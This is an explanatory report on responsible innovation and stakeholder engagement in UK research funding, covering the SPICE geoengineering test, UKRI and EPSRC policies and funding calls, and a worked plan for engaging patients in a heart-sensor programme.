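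The patent application predated SPICE and covered a way of carrying particles into the stratosphere by balloon. *Canceled*, Cressey's news report for *Nature*, names Hunt and Peter Davidson, a consultant, as two of the people behind it. Davidson had been a mentor at the sandpit, where mentors helped recommend which projects to fund, but he said he had stayed out of the discussions of SPICE. He also said EPSRC knew he might have intellectual property. Another mentor knew of Davidson's commercial interests but not of the application, and was unhappy when he found out. Watson said the team learned the details only a year into the project.

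Cressey reported no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly. Hunt said patents were "completely normal" in engineering and that any income would go to climate charities. But the SPICE partners had agreed not to profit from their results, and campaigners already suspected their motives, so news of a patent was likely to be especially damaging.

Later accounts tend to focus on this one cause. Pidgeon and colleagues say the cancellation was "primarily" due to the patent, and SRM360's *SPICE*, an entry in an online guide to outdoor experiments, attributes it to concerns over a conflict of interest. Watson's statement does not call it the main cause. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, an account from inside the team, gives similar weight to the patent and the lack of rules for research. It adds that engagement had shown people could not consider the test separately from what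 it might lead to.

These explanations are compatible. EPSRC's refusal to release the money kept the balloon on the ground until the spring of 2012. By then, the patent and the lack of rules had made the team reluctant to keep trying. Engagement contributed to the delay and probably to the team's doubts. None of these sources supports the common claim that the public rejected the experiment, and EPSRC never formally turned it down.

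### Did engagement steer SPICE or just stop it?

Supporters of responsible innovation can point out that outside views changed what a research team did, which is rare. The panel asked for more engagement, the funder waited for it, and the team learned that its critics objected to the purpose of the test rather than its safety. The rest of SPICE continued, and the engineers used kites and laboratory measurements to check their models instead, although they regarded the loss of the balloon data as a serious setback.

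The case against is also strong. People generally agreed that the test was harmless, and almost everyone in the workshops would have allowed it. Watson's main objection was the lack of international rules, which no university team could have supplied. Hunt argued that geoengineering is cheap enough for some country to try it one day regardless of any agreement, so careful research should come first. Watson himself complained that researchers elsewhere had run field trials with no governance at all.

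Scrutiny may also fall mainly on researchers who are candid about their aims. Stilgoe and colleagues compare SPICE with E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from around the same time. E-PEACE was clearly relevant to geoengineering but was not labelled as such, and it attracted much less attention. A future team could conclude that it should describe its balloon experiment as weather research to avoid scrutiny.

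The evidence narrowly favours steering. The workshop participants had supported the test only on certain conditions. They wanted openness and some progress on international rules, and in May 2012 the team could not honestly offer either, because of the patent and because no such rules existed. Stopping was therefore closer to what they had asked for than the headline finding suggests. But the patent came to light through disclosure within the project, and the workshops had hardly discussed intellectual property. If nobody had applied for a patent, the team might well have completed its engagement, gone back to the panel and flown the balloon.

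Macnaghten and Owen wrote in *Nature* in November 2011, while the test was still on hold, that EPSRC should have had the framework in place before anyone conceived the project, that nobody should have announced a date before the team met the criteria, and that the social research needed money and staff earlier. Watson (2011), in *DECC response to HOME as reported by geoengineeringpolitics blog*, quotes the passage and broadly agrees with it. He adds that the team had needed clearer signals about the stage gate, and that he worried people would think the team had ignored the panel.

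These sensible lessons about timing come from two people who had designed and chaired the stage gate. Murphy and colleagues, who had no part in it, were more interested in how the groups dealt with each other. They describe the stage gate as relatively coercive because the scientists had to take part. They are more forgiving about "pass pending", which they see as loose wording that lets people with different interests keep working together, even if it causes problems later. They also noticed that both sides of the argument used the same process. In September 2011 the universities cited the stage gate as evidence that going ahead was responsible, and in 2012 EPSRC cited responsible innovation to justify the cancellation.

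### Solar geoengineering returns

UK funders have since returned to solar geoengineering with far more money. NERC is spending £10.5 million on four projects that run from 2025 to 2030 and use only computer models and historical data. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) describes a public dialogue that NERC also commissioned with Sciencewise. In the autumn of 2025, 52 people from five parts of the UK spent more than 17 hours on the subject, in four workshops and online, and heard from 19 specialists. Most participants had never heard of solar geoengineering, and some compared it to science fiction.

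Their conclusions were similar to those of the 32 people in 2011. Many strongly supported research, especially computer modelling, as long as it followed ethical principles. They had mixed views on moving from models to real experiments, although some explicitly supported small, carefully controlled outdoor tests. They showed little support for large experiments or for using the technology, which many saw as a last resort. Many wanted a system of global governance before any field trials, a condition that would have ruled out SPICE.

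The participants drew up six principles for research:

- It should do no harm to people or the environment.
- It should not distract from cutting emissions.
- It should involve global collaboration, fairness between countries and international oversight.
- Researchers should inform and engage the public.
- It should put the public good and future generations first.
- It should be transparent, honest and accountable.

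They could not agree on whether to bar private companies from the research, and some doubted that anyone could live up to the principles.

NERC says that the principles will inform how UKRI approaches this research, and that it will work with the government and other funders on a framework. These were still promises when the dialogue report came out in March 2026. The dialogue also came too late to influence NERC's most important decision, which was to fund modelling and no outdoor work, because participants discussed projects that NERC had already chosen.

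The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder outside UKRI that EPSRC's policy does not cover, now handles the outdoor tests. Its £56.8 million "Exploring Climate Cooling" programme supports 22 teams, some of which may run small, controlled experiments outdoors under what Hopkins Van Mil calls "strict principles". ARIA's conditions include publishing an environmental assessment and consulting local communities before a test begins. This is an improvement on 2011, when the SPICE team announced its test before finishing its engagement. But local consultation would have missed most of the opposition to SPICE, which came from people who lived far from the site and did not object on safety grounds.

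The NERC dialogue does not fill this gap, because participants received information about ARIA but did not explore outdoor experiments in depth. Hopkins Van Mil recommends a separate public deliberation on what types and sizes of test people would accept.

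## Is stakeholder engagement required, or only recommended?

EPSRC could insist that the SPICE team engage with stakeholders because it had made funding for the balloon test conditional on their doing so. Most teams it funds face no such condition. As of late 2026, EPSRC expects researchers to talk to the public and other stakeholders "where appropriate", and applicants for UKRI research grants must answer a question about ethics and responsible innovation. A team can satisfy both rules without speaking to anyone outside its university. Engagement is compulsory only when a particular scheme requires it, and the groups researchers are expected to talk to vary widely between schemes.

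### EPSRC's general policy

In its policy, last updated in January 2026, EPSRC expects researchers to work ethically and legally, to reflect on their own motives, and to "anticipate, reflect and engage on" the wider effects and value of their work. The policy uses the words "where appropriate" only for dialogue with other people. Theorists are therefore still expected to think about consequences, but they may reasonably conclude that they have nobody to consult.

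EPSRC only recommends that all researchers show awareness of and commitment to the framework. It accepts that a detailed look may be premature or unwarranted in some research, but says that in other areas the approach may be "highly recommended or even required". It does not list those areas, so applicants have to check each funding call. It also does not say who decides when dialogue is appropriate. In practice, applicants decide first, and reviewers may disagree.

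EPSRC expects less of universities. They should acknowledge the principles, accept a role in promoting them, and help researchers develop responsible innovation as "a core capability", working with other disciplines and people outside the university. An auditor could not easily check any of this. By contrast, under UKRI's *Policy on the governance of good research practice*, every organisation it funds should name a senior person responsible for research integrity, publish that person's contact details and produce an annual statement.

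Leaving so much open is sensible because a rule strict enough to make the designers of a heart sensor talk to patients would also make mathematicians consult stakeholders about a theorem, which would waste those people's time. The weakness is that researchers decide whether to consult stakeholders, and they have the most to lose if the responses are unwelcome.

### The question on the application form

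UKRI's standard form covers responsive mode, which UKRI now calls "applicant-led" funding, and most themed calls use the same core questions. UKRI's guide to the form, *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, gives the relevant question as "What are the ethical or RRI implications and issues relating to the proposed work?" Applicants who think there are none must explain why.

Assessors look for evidence that applicants have identified and evaluated:

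- the relevant ethical and responsible innovation issues, both in the topic and in how the team will design and carry out the project
- the wider implications of the work
- ways to maximise its benefits to society, the environment and the economy
- ways to minimise unintended harm, such as misuse or accidents
- how the team will manage all this over the life of the project

The list does not mention stakeholder engagement, so an applicant could write a strong answer without consulting anyone. Of EPSRC's four verbs, it covers "anticipate" well and "reflect" in part, reduces "act" to managing the issues that the team has identified, and omits "engage".

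A good assessor may still reward engagement, since asking people is one of the better ways to find out a project's wider implications. Individual councils can also add their own guidance and questions. In its 2026 calls, EPSRC refers applicants to two UKRI documents for more detail on what it expects. One is the general page on responsible innovation, which links to the EPSRC framework and its "where appropriate" wording. The other is a position statement on ethical research with 11 principles. One principle is that researchers should be clear about the nature of their work and communicate this to the public, but the principles don't include consulting the public about it.

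### What changed in May 2026

At the start of May 2026, UKRI introduced "structured research policy questions" for all new funding opportunities. The questions are mandatory for research grants and fellowships, and UKRI applies them to other funding where relevant. UKRI says they cover research security, ethics and responsible innovation, and official development assistance (overseas aid).

Under ethics and responsible innovation, applicants still answer the general question, but they must now also answer specific questions on four subjects. For the first, misuse, they must explain how someone could misuse the research and what they will do about it. UKRI's definition of misuse includes harmful uses, accidental release, and research that malicious people might target. The other subjects are animals, human participants in health research, and genetically modified organisms, and applicants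 can indicate that these do not apply to them.

Much of the pressure for these changes came from the life sciences. A University of Nottingham briefing, *UKRI/BBSRC Policy Updates and UKRI Funding Service Function Changes* (forwarded by Perez Vallejos, 2025), traces the misuse question to an October 2025 joint statement by the research councils for biology and medicine. The councils were worried about harm, including deliberate harm, from research they had funded, and planned to give reviewers guidance on judging how well applicants had dealt with the risk. The new questions on animals followed a revised UKRI policy and a government strategy for replacing animals in science.

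The form is therefore much more detailed about some issues than others. Suppose the heart sensor team plans a trial with patients. UKRI may ask what kind of participation the trial involves, how the team has designed it, whether it will take place in the National Health Service, and whether the team will consider diversity and inclusion. These are good questions about patients as research subjects, but they don't cover whether patients want to be monitored at home. The team would have to raise that itself under the general question.

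The security questions are about what UKRI calls "trusted research and innovation", which is separate from responsible innovation and means protecting intellectual property, sensitive research, people and infrastructure from theft, misuse and exploitation. Applicants say who they will collaborate with, whether they need an export licence, and which parts of the National Security and Investment Act their project relates to. (The Act lets the government intervene in deals that threaten national security.) UKRI staff assess the answers before making an award. They can ask for more information, require extra safeguards on riskier projects and change the terms of the grant, so a security answer can affect an award more directly than anything an applicant writes about engagement.

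### Four funding calls compared

EPSRC and other funders can turn a general expectation into a condition in their funding calls. Three calls from 2026 cover quantum technology, AI and engineering biology. EPSRC's *Hybrid Algorithms for Quantum Advantage*, which closed in August, offered up to £11.4 million for methods that divide a calculation between quantum and ordinary computers. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, which closed in October, offered up to £10 million for speculative research into how AI systems work and why they produce particular outputs. Innovate UK's *Engineering Biology Collaborative R&D*, which closed in November, offered up to £8.5 million for business-led projects that redesign cells, enzymes and other biological systems.

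EPSRC's health call, *Research and partnership hubs for a healthy society*, is a useful contrast. EPSRC expected to fund three to five large centres, each costing up to £12.5 million, and invited applicants had a March 2026 deadline.

| Call | Whom must the team involve? | What do assessors judge? | Is there money for engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum algorithms (EPSRC) | A suitable partner, "where appropriate and relevant" | Ethics and responsible innovation, in up to 500 words; awareness of customers and end users, as part of the research plan | Teams can claim for secondments, staff exchanges and travel |
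| Explainable AI (UKRI) | Nobody outside the team | Ethics and responsible innovation, with no criterion on engagement | Teams can claim for travel and dissemination |
| Engineering biology (Innovate UK) | At least one named end user with a defined role | Wider impacts, including negative social ones; no question on responsible innovation | An end user can join as a funded partner |
| Health hubs (EPSRC) | Patients, the public, and health and care professionals | Patient and public involvement, in up to 1,500 words; ethics and responsible innovation separately, in up to 500 | Teams must explain how they will reimburse the people they involve |

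None of the four calls sets aside money for engagement. A team that wants to hold workshops must pay for them from the same budget as salaries and computing, and will probably compete against teams that spent everything on research. There are small signs of support, however. Applicants to the EPSRC calls can now name members of the public, such as people with personal experience of an illness, as part of the core team. Responsible AI UK has also invited bids to run public engagement events as part of its funding for AI skills.

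The most direct instruction on responsible innovation is a single sentence in the quantum call, where applicants are "expected to work within the EPSRC framework". The call's detailed demands concern end users. EPSRC suggests companies, government departments and charities, and expects named partners to contribute cash or help in kind. It also wants the case for impact to target parts of the economy that drive growth or public services that could improve. A team may learn a lot from these stakeholders, but they are mostly organisations with a reason to want the technology. The list omits people who might lose from it, such as those whose encrypted records a powerful quantum computer could one day expose.

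A second quantum call has the same emphasis. Applicants to EPSRC's *Centre for Quantum Commercialisation Skills*, worth up to £11.3 million, must set out "clear plans" for engaging with collaborators, mainly businesses, investors and public bodies, throughout the centre's life. The centre must also teach responsible innovation, for which EPSRC gives research security, diversity and environmental sustainability as examples. A researcher could complete a course on these topics without learning that the framework includes dialogue with the public.

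Ethics and responsible innovation is one of five assessment areas in the AI call. EPSRC is using distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. Each proposal receives up to eight reviews, which determine its rank, with no panel afterwards. An algorithm assigns the proposals so that reviewers cannot improve their own chances by marking down a rival. This is probably a fair way to judge technical ideas, but it is less clearly suited to judging responsible innovation, since most reviewers are likely to be AI researchers who may know no more about it than the applicants they are reviewing.

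UKRI also excludes projects that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics from this call, although it welcomes interdisciplinary work. The topic itself involves other people, because an explanation is only useful if its audience understands it, and UKRI lists how different audiences understand explanations among the questions the field addresses. A team could therefore include a study with nurses or benefit claimants, as long as most of the project was technical, but it would have to think of this itself. Leaving engagement out is defensible as proportionate for two-year projects that UKRI does not expect to produce a usable AI model, but it fits badly with Collingridge's case for acting early.

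Responsible innovation has spread to other kinds of AI support. *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science*, a December 2025 invitation to apply for time on the UK's public AI supercomputers, includes "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" among its selection criteria. The panel consists of AI and scientific researchers and computing experts.

Innovate UK's engineering biology competition is open to projects in food, farming and gene editing, so it is closer than the other calls to the GM crops that caused so much trouble in the 1990s. Yet the brief has no question on responsible innovation or public dialogue. EPSRC's policy doesn't apply to Innovate UK, which runs this competition with the biology research council. Innovate UK does require projects to involve an end user, a downstream organisation that would use the new product or process or benefit directly from it.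 Applicants must give this organisation a definite role in running or carrying out the project, such as a seat on the advisory board. This requirement is firmer than any in the quantum or AI calls, and a customer on the board could well change what a company makes. But a food manufacturer that wants a new enzyme cannot be relied on to represent the people who will eat the product.

Applicants must describe the expected social effects of their project, good and bad, and assessors score the answer. Applicants can write this answer without asking anyone affected. In 2023, applicants to Innovate UK's *Engineering Biology Collaborative R&D Round 2* also answered a scored question on equality and diversity, which gave involving "diverse end users to understand their needs" as an example of good practice. Innovate UK dropped that question from the 2026 round.

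EPSRC does require engagement from its health hubs. Each hub must appoint a named lead for patient and public involvement, submit a plan, and involve people at every stage of the research. Applicants must explain how they will design the research programme with patients and other users, what training everyone will need, and how they will evaluate the results. The section on patient involvement has three times the word limit of the section on ethics and responsible innovation, and assessors judge the two sections separately.

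This is easier in health because patients are simple to identify and medical research has established ways of involving them. A quantum computing team would struggle to name its equivalent of a patient, which is a good reason not to copy the hub rules into every call. But that difficulty does not explain why a call on AI explanations, which always have an audience, should include no request for engagement.

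### A university's guidance and a standard for companies

UKRI also gives universities Impact Acceleration Accounts (IAAs) to help move research into use, and each university chooses which projects to fund. The University of Glasgow's *Responsible Research and Innovation Guidance for IAA Applicants*, written for 2025-26, goes further on engagement than UKRI's own form. Applicants should explain how they have involved partners, stakeholders or intended users in developing the project, and how those people's views appear in the plan, if possible with a letter of support. Glasgow also tells applicants to be specific instead of pointing to a policy.

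This comes close to asking whether anyone changed the project, which UKRI does not ask. Glasgow also advises applicants to consider whether differences in money or status might stop a partner from voicing concerns, and to discuss early on who will own any intellectual property. These are suggestions in a guidance document, though, and a letter of support is weak evidence of influence. People write such letters when they like a project, so the application will probably leave out users who thought it was a bad idea.

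BSI, the UK's national standards body, publishes a guide for companies called PAS 440 (PAS stands for "publicly available specification"). Innovate UK led its development, and UKRI describes it as guidance to help companies adopt responsible approaches to innovation efficiently. UKRI advises companies to consider how a new product, service, process or business model might affect them, their customers and suppliers, their investors, and wider society and the environment, and then to act on what they find.

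PAS 440 is voluntary. UKRI calls it "a powerful tool" in its position statement, but Innovate UK does not mention it in the 2026 engineering biology brief. A company can therefore win up to £2.5 million of project work in a sensitive field without having heard of PAS 440.

### Who checks after the award?

Under UKRI's standard grant terms, as UKRI summarises them, researchers must identify the ethical issues in their project, take them to the relevant review body and get approval before starting any work that needs it. UKRI does not give this approval itself. Engagement has no comparable process, so no committee has to be satisfied that a team has talked to enough people.

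EPSRC asks for progress reports. Teams funded under the quantum call will probably report every year, and those funded under the AI call can expect a survey after three months and a report at the end of each year. The funders will settle the details when they make the awards. They could ask what stakeholders said and what the team did about it, but neither call commits them to doing so.

Under its policy on good research practice, UKRI can respond to research misconduct by rejecting a researcher's applications, removing the person from a grant, barring them from applying again, recovering unspent money and, as a last resort, ending the funding. It can also suspend payments to a university that repeatedly mishandles allegations. The researcher's employer has to investigate first, because UKRI is "not a regulator" and mainly checks that universities have proper procedures and follow them. The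 policy covers the seven research councils. Innovate UK has its own monitoring arrangements.

These penalties would be hard to use against a team that neglected engagement. UKRI's definition of misconduct covers fabrication, falsification, plagiarism, misrepresentation, mishandling allegations, and breaches of legal, ethical and professional duties. Its examples of such breaches include failing to obtain consent and misusing personal data, but not failing to consult stakeholders. A team that quietly dropped a workshop promised in its application would probably not be guilty of misconduct, although reporting a public workshop it had never held would probably count as fabrication.

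The best time for a funder to require engagement is before it hands over the money. Award holders must follow the conditions of their call as well as UKRI's general terms, so EPSRC could make part of a grant depend on engagement, as it did with SPICE. The condition would have to specify which work cannot start until it is met, and someone outside the research team would have to decide whether the team had met it.

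## How does a research programme build stakeholder engagement?

Most UK funding schemes leave the design of engagement to the research team. The team has to decide why it wants to involve other people, whom to ask, when, by what method, who will run the sessions and how much to spend. It also has to make sure that somebody uses the results. The team should settle its reason before choosing a method, such as a workshop, because almost every later choice depends on that reason.

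### Three reasons to engage

*"Opening up" and "closing down"* (Stirling, 2008) distinguishes instrumental, normative and substantive motives for involving people in decisions about technology. Organisers with an instrumental motive want to gain something, usually trust or acceptance. Those with a normative motive think people have a right to a say in what affects them, and those with a substantive motive expect involvement to improve the decisions.

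Each motive would lead the heart sensor team to design its engagement differently. If it wants acceptance, it will probably wait until it has a working prototype, invite as many patients as it can and measure whether they like the sensor more afterwards. If it thinks patients have a right to be heard, it will take most care over who gets a place, pay people so that poorer patients can come, and give the group some control over the outcome, even if it learns nothing new. If it wants a better sensor, it will start early and look for people who know things the engineers don't, and six nurses who work night shifts may be enough.

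Motives for engagement are usually mixed. In its healthcare guidance, EPSRC gives applicants two instrumental reasons for early dialogue: it will "increase public acceptability" and help to prevent "public perception challenges". EPSRC also gives a substantive reason, which is that engagement can improve the direction of the research.

The same mixture appears in research on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, such as malaria-carrying mosquitoes. According to *Knowledge engagement in gene drive research for malaria control*, most governance documents in this field justify engagement as the right thing to do or as a way to secure acceptance. The researchers' African partners put more weight on what local knowledge could add to the technology.

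Organisers may also disguise their motives. *Participation in 'big style'*, an article about a German citizens' dialogue on future technologies, notes that some scholars argue for public participation as a matter of principle when they need it to bring about changes they already favour. A team can check its own motives by asking what participants could say that would change its plans. If nothing would, the team is planning a publicity event and should describe it as one.

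Wanting acceptance is reasonable, since a sensor that patients refuse to wear helps nobody. But a team that measures success by acceptance will treat a refusal as a failure, even though it may be the team's most useful finding. The other two motives, making decisions more rigorous and making them more democratic, are easier to combine. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) argues that engagement can do both for choices about biotechnology. The two motives compete mainly when money is short and the team has to choose between the six nurses and a broader group.

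Whatever its reason for engaging stakeholders, the team should write it down. Researchers seldom do this in standard terms. *Towards socially robust policy modelling*, a review of public involvement in computer models for policy, sorted papers by five recognised rationales. None of the papers used these terms explicitly, so the reviewers had to infer the rationales from the goals and benefits each paper described.

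### Whom to include, and when

A heart sensor could have too many stakeholders for a research team to involve them all. *Stakeholder-driven research in the European Climate and Energy Modelling Forum* (Fejzic and Usher, 2024) describes how to narrow them down. The team lists possible stakeholders, sorts them into categories and then selects the people it will invite.

Teams often sort stakeholders on a grid of interest against influence. The company that will make the sensor scores high on both. A widow with heart failure who lives alone has much at stake but almost no influence, so a team that treats the grid as a ranking will leave her out. Fejzic and Usher also describe a method in which stakeholders categorise themselves, which gives organisers less room to impose their own view. A team can then make the final selection by choosing people who differ as much as possible in age, career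 stage, location and so on. With 15 places, this makes more sense than trying to mirror the population.

Few researchers report in any detail how they engage stakeholders. Fejzic and Usher searched for papers on stakeholder workshops in European climate and energy research and found only 11 relevant ones among 1,463 articles. Papers rarely defined "stakeholder". Fejzic and Usher's own series of workshops produced 82 ranked research questions on nine themes, which gave outsiders a say in what researchers should study. But they list policymakers, researchers, companies and non-governmental organisations as examples of stakeholders, and do not mention energy bill payers.

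The heart sensor team's list should include patients who have refused monitoring, relatives who would have to respond to an alarm, and people whose local clinic might lose staff if the sensor works. Alfred (2025), in *An Introduction to Responsible Research & Innovation*, training slides for the UK Research Integrity Office, advises researchers to decide whom to engage based on what they learned from anticipating and reflecting. They should also plan how to reach under-represented groups and consider whether they need training or a partner to engage them well.

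EPSRC's healthcare guidance tells applicants to consider when engagement "will be able to influence your research direction or trajectory". Applicants can work this out by listing the project's main decisions, dating each one, and scheduling an engagement session before each date.

Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe (2009), in *Acting in an Uncertain World*, identify three points at which non-specialists can join research: when researchers define the problem, when they organise who will work on it, and when they apply laboratory results outside the laboratory. In a project on home monitoring devices, for example, patients who help define the problem can ask whether they need monitoring at all or only a clinic they can reach by phone, while those who join at the end can only help fit a finished device into people's homes.

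Starting engagement early is difficult because there is usually no money to pay anyone before a grant arrives. A reasonable compromise is to hold a few short conversations while writing the proposal, then paid sessions in the first months of the grant. This works only if the proposal leaves some decisions open, and applicants may worry that reviewers will mistake this for poor planning.

### What each method can tell a project

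| Method | What it can tell a project | What it cannot tell a project |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | What one person knows, does or fears, including things they would not say in front of others | How people respond to each other's arguments |
| Advisory group | Whether the plans still make sense as the project changes | How the project looks to a newcomer, since members get used to the team and its assumptions |
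| Co-design workshops, where users and researchers work on the design together | How to make the product work for the people in the room | Whether anyone should build it, unless the organisers ask |
| Citizens' jury | What a small, mixed group concludes on a specific question after hearing evidence | What proportion of the population would agree |
| Public dialogue | Which hopes, worries and conditions people attach to a whole field of research | Which of two prototypes to choose |

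Citizens' juries and public dialogues are expensive, so a small project usually relies on interviews, an advisory group and one or two workshops. It can also use the results of a dialogue that a research council has already paid for.

Specialists tend to underestimate what lay people can do with technical material. Callon and colleagues describe a Japanese consensus conference on gene therapy, a method close to a citizens' jury, in which a lay panel receives training, questions experts and writes its conclusions. A clinician gave the panel a consent form that the clinician had tested and trusted. The panel thought patients would find it incomprehensible, and objected to a line asking patients to leave their bodies to medicine if the treatment went badly. An opinion poll would not have uncovered these problems, because nobody would have thought to ask about the consent form.

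Panels need time to reach that standard. In France in 1998, the organisers of a similar conference on genetically modified food gave 15 citizens two weekends of training. A focus group, by contrast, typically brings together about six people for two hours. Callon and colleagues think focus groups are good at drawing out half-formed expectations, but too brief and superficial for much more.

### Testing the quality of engagement

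The tests that Stilgoe and colleagues borrowed from Callon and colleagues cover intensity, openness and quality, and each has two parts.

*Intensity* depends on how early non-specialists take part and on whether the different groups have to deal with each other's concerns. If patients and nurses submit separate wish lists, the exercise scores low on intensity, even if the lists are long.

*Openness* depends on how diverse the groups are, how independent they are of established organisations, and whether people can check what their representatives say on their behalf. A heart charity's policy officer may be an excellent member of an advisory group, but the team should ask when the officer last consulted patients.

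*Quality* depends on whether participants can develop an argument and answer objections, and on whether the discussion continues for long enough to get anywhere.

Callon and colleagues add three practical conditions. Everyone needs the time, money and training to take part on equal terms, the organisers must record who contributed what, and participants must know the rules in advance. They warn that without resources for equal access, even the best procedure turns into a "masquerade" for people who are already used to being heard.

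French public inquiries into roads, power lines and other projects show that a procedure can look open and achieve little. Any resident can comment, but few do, only about 5% of the opinions are negative, and the comments rarely seem to alter the project. Local associations have sometimes made inquiries much more effective by taking forms door to door.

No single method does well on every test. An advisory group that meets for four years has plenty of continuity, but with ten members its diversity is limited. A jury can be more diverse, but it disbands within weeks. This is a good argument for combining methods. The tests also assess only the discussion, not what happens afterwards.

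### Cards and a beehive

Researchers who have never done this often don't know where to start. The UKRI-funded Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme helped Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute develop its prompt cards for them. *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* (Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2023) describes the first public version. It had 18 main cards, each with a concept, some questions and a few suggested actions, and five more for sorting them by priority. A group could finish the whole deck in 20 to 30 minutes.

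Portillo and colleagues ran 12 sessions with an average of 14 people. Postgraduate students in computer science, who had to write a responsible innovation plan for their PhD proposals, said the cards made them think of things they had missed. Other users found some cards too obvious and thought one title, "Hard to reach", was inappropriate. The sessions went better with a facilitator.

Later versions of the card deck include instructions, example exercises and two cards that list possible stakeholders. By October 2024, Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute had distributed more than 300 printed decks, and all 61 people who had answered its survey liked the cards. That is encouraging, but people who disliked the cards may have been less likely to respond, and a positive response does not show that the cards changed a project.

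The Moral-IT deck, an earlier set of cards, prompts technology developers to reflect on the ethical aspects of their work. Portillo and colleagues had found it useful but wanted something quicker that covered responsible innovation more broadly. A research team can easily spend a productive hour with either deck without involving anyone outside the team. It will still have to invite other people afterwards, though the session will give it better questions and perhaps a list of whom to invite.

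The Beehive framework helps a research team keep track of what stakeholders say. It is a diagram of hexagonal cells that the team can fill in on a shared online whiteboard. The team first gathers views and possible futures, then reflects on them, and then decides what to do. It uses the cells to record who took part, what worried them, which aims conflicted and why it made each choice. The team goes through this cycle two or three times, returning to concerns it could not deal with earlier. The framework gives no guidance on whose concern should prevail, so the team still has to make and defend that judgement.

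### Who should run it?

If the engineers run the sessions themselves, they hear the answers directly, but patients may be too polite to criticise the sensor in front of the people who built it. Hiring an outside facilitator solves that problem, but the engineers may then see only a summary. The best arrangement is usually an independent facilitator with a few engineers in the room, mainly to listen. Callon and colleagues report a rule among focus group practitioners that the person leading the discussion must not be an expert.

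Larger programmes may employ a responsible innovation researcher, often a social scientist, whose idea of the job may differ from the team's. For *The roles of responsible innovation researchers in research projects*, Stahl, Owoseni and Ten Holter (2025) surveyed such researchers online about how they see their work. Respondents took on some of the roles described in earlier literature but not others, and described several new ones.

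From the results, Stahl and colleagues developed five propositions, which Fondazione Bassetti's *Focus on reflexivity in the Journal of Responsible Innovation* (2025) summarises:

- The roles that researchers describe fall into recognisable clusters.
- A researcher's role influences the impact they expect to have on the project.
- Demographic characteristics influence which role a researcher describes.
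- Taking a critical stance affects both the role and the expected impact.
- So do the characteristics of the project.

These are proposals for further research, and they concern how people describe their roles, which may differ from what they do. Still, a researcher who sees the job as helping the sensor succeed will probably plan different workshops from one who sees it as asking whether the sensor is a good idea. As a precaution, the programme should discuss the role before it appoints anyone, and put in writing whether the researcher may criticise the project in public.

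### A worked example: four years and £4 million

Suppose the heart sensor team wins £4 million for a four-year programme. Its main motive for engagement is substantive, but it also thinks patients have a right to influence a device that will monitor them at home. It plans to finalise the hardware design in month 18 and test the sensor in people's homes in the third year. The figures in this plan are invented.

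| Activity | When | People | Hours each | Payments at £25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour interviews with patients, relatives, nurses and people who have refused monitoring | Months 1–4 | 24 | 1 | £600 |
| Three co-design workshops with the same group | Months 5–8 | 15 | 9 | £3,375 |
| Advisory group, which meets four times a year | Years 1–4 | 10 | 48 | £12,000 |
| Four-day citizens' jury on what home monitoring should and should not replace | Months 14–15 | 18 | 24 | £10,800 |
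| Four discussion groups of people testing the sensor, which meet twice each | Months 28–32 | 24 | 4 | £2,400 |
| **Total** | | **91** | | **£29,175** |

The programme therefore involves 91 people in 24 interviews and 31 group sessions. Payments are only a small part of the cost:

- A half-time engagement lead costs £120,000 over four years, on the assumption that a full-time post costs £60,000 a year.
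- Six engineers and clinicians each spend five days a year on engagement. That makes 120 days, or £36,000 at £300 a day.
- An independent facilitator and a recruitment agency for the jury cost £25,000.
- Rooms, travel, meals and substitute care for participants' relatives cost £35,000.

The total is £245,175, or about 6% of the budget. Almost two-thirds of it is staff time, and only 12% goes to the people whose views the team wants. A project manager will be most tempted to cut the engineers' 120 days, but without them the engineers would have no chance to hear those views.

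The plan's costs can be checked against one published price. In a book first published in French in 2001, Callon and colleagues put a six-person focus group at about US$1,000 a session. Allowing for inflation, the plan sets aside £1,500 for each of its eight discussion group sessions, with £300 for payments and £1,200 from the budget for rooms and travel. The other rates are assumptions, which a real team should replace with its own university's figures.

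The team also sets aside £80,000, another 2% of the budget, for changing the design. Without this reserve, it might agree with participants' suggestions but be unable to pay for them.

### From a concern to a decision

A programme board controls the budget, and two members of the advisory group sit on it. Before the jury meets, the board promises to answer each of its recommendations in writing and not to fix the hardware design until it has done so. The engagement lead keeps a log, which the board reviews every quarter. Five of its entries might look like this:

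| Concern | Who raised it, and when | What the team decided | Who decided, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at night would frighten people who live alone | Patients, interviews, month 3 | Changed: the sensor takes a second reading before it sounds a night alarm | Chief engineer and lead clinician, month 5 |
| Nobody at the clinic reads alerts at weekends | Nurses, workshop, month 7 | Changed: only clinics with someone on weekend duty can join the home trial | Board, month 9 |
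| Insurers might demand the readings | Privacy campaigner, advisory group, month 10 | Partly changed: the clinic holds the data instead of the manufacturer, and the team alerts EPSRC to the wider issue | Board, month 12 |
| Monitoring should not replace seeing a nurse | Jury, month 15 | Changed: the trial keeps all clinic visits, and the team no longer counts fewer appointments as a success | Board, month 18 |
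| The battery is too bulky | Discussion groups, month 30 | Refused: a smaller battery would need charging twice a day | Chief engineer, month 31 |

In a log of participants' suggestions, the refusals are as important as the changes. If the log shows that the team accepted every suggestion, either the participants raised nothing difficult or somebody has left out the suggestions the team rejected. The dates show whether participants raised a concern before the decision it was supposed to influence. A log cannot prove that the team would not have made the same change anyway, but an entry written at the time is better evidence than an engineer's memory three years later.

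The leaders of very large programmes need short summaries of the ethical and social issues. In the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that Alfred uses as an example, ethics rapporteurs wrote one page on the issues in each subproject. These summaries gave the project an overview that nobody could have got from hundreds of pages of workshop notes.

### How engagement goes wrong

Sometimes a team starts engagement when the design is already fixed. The clearest sign is that the team cannot name a decision that the session might change. Participants notice this when the questions are all about colours, leaflets and training. The team should look for decisions that are still open, such as who gets the device first or what happens to the data, and tell participants that the rest is settled. Next time, it should put the engagement dates in the project plan before it orders any equipment.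 SPICE is a warning here, because its balloon test was announced before the team had finished its engagement.

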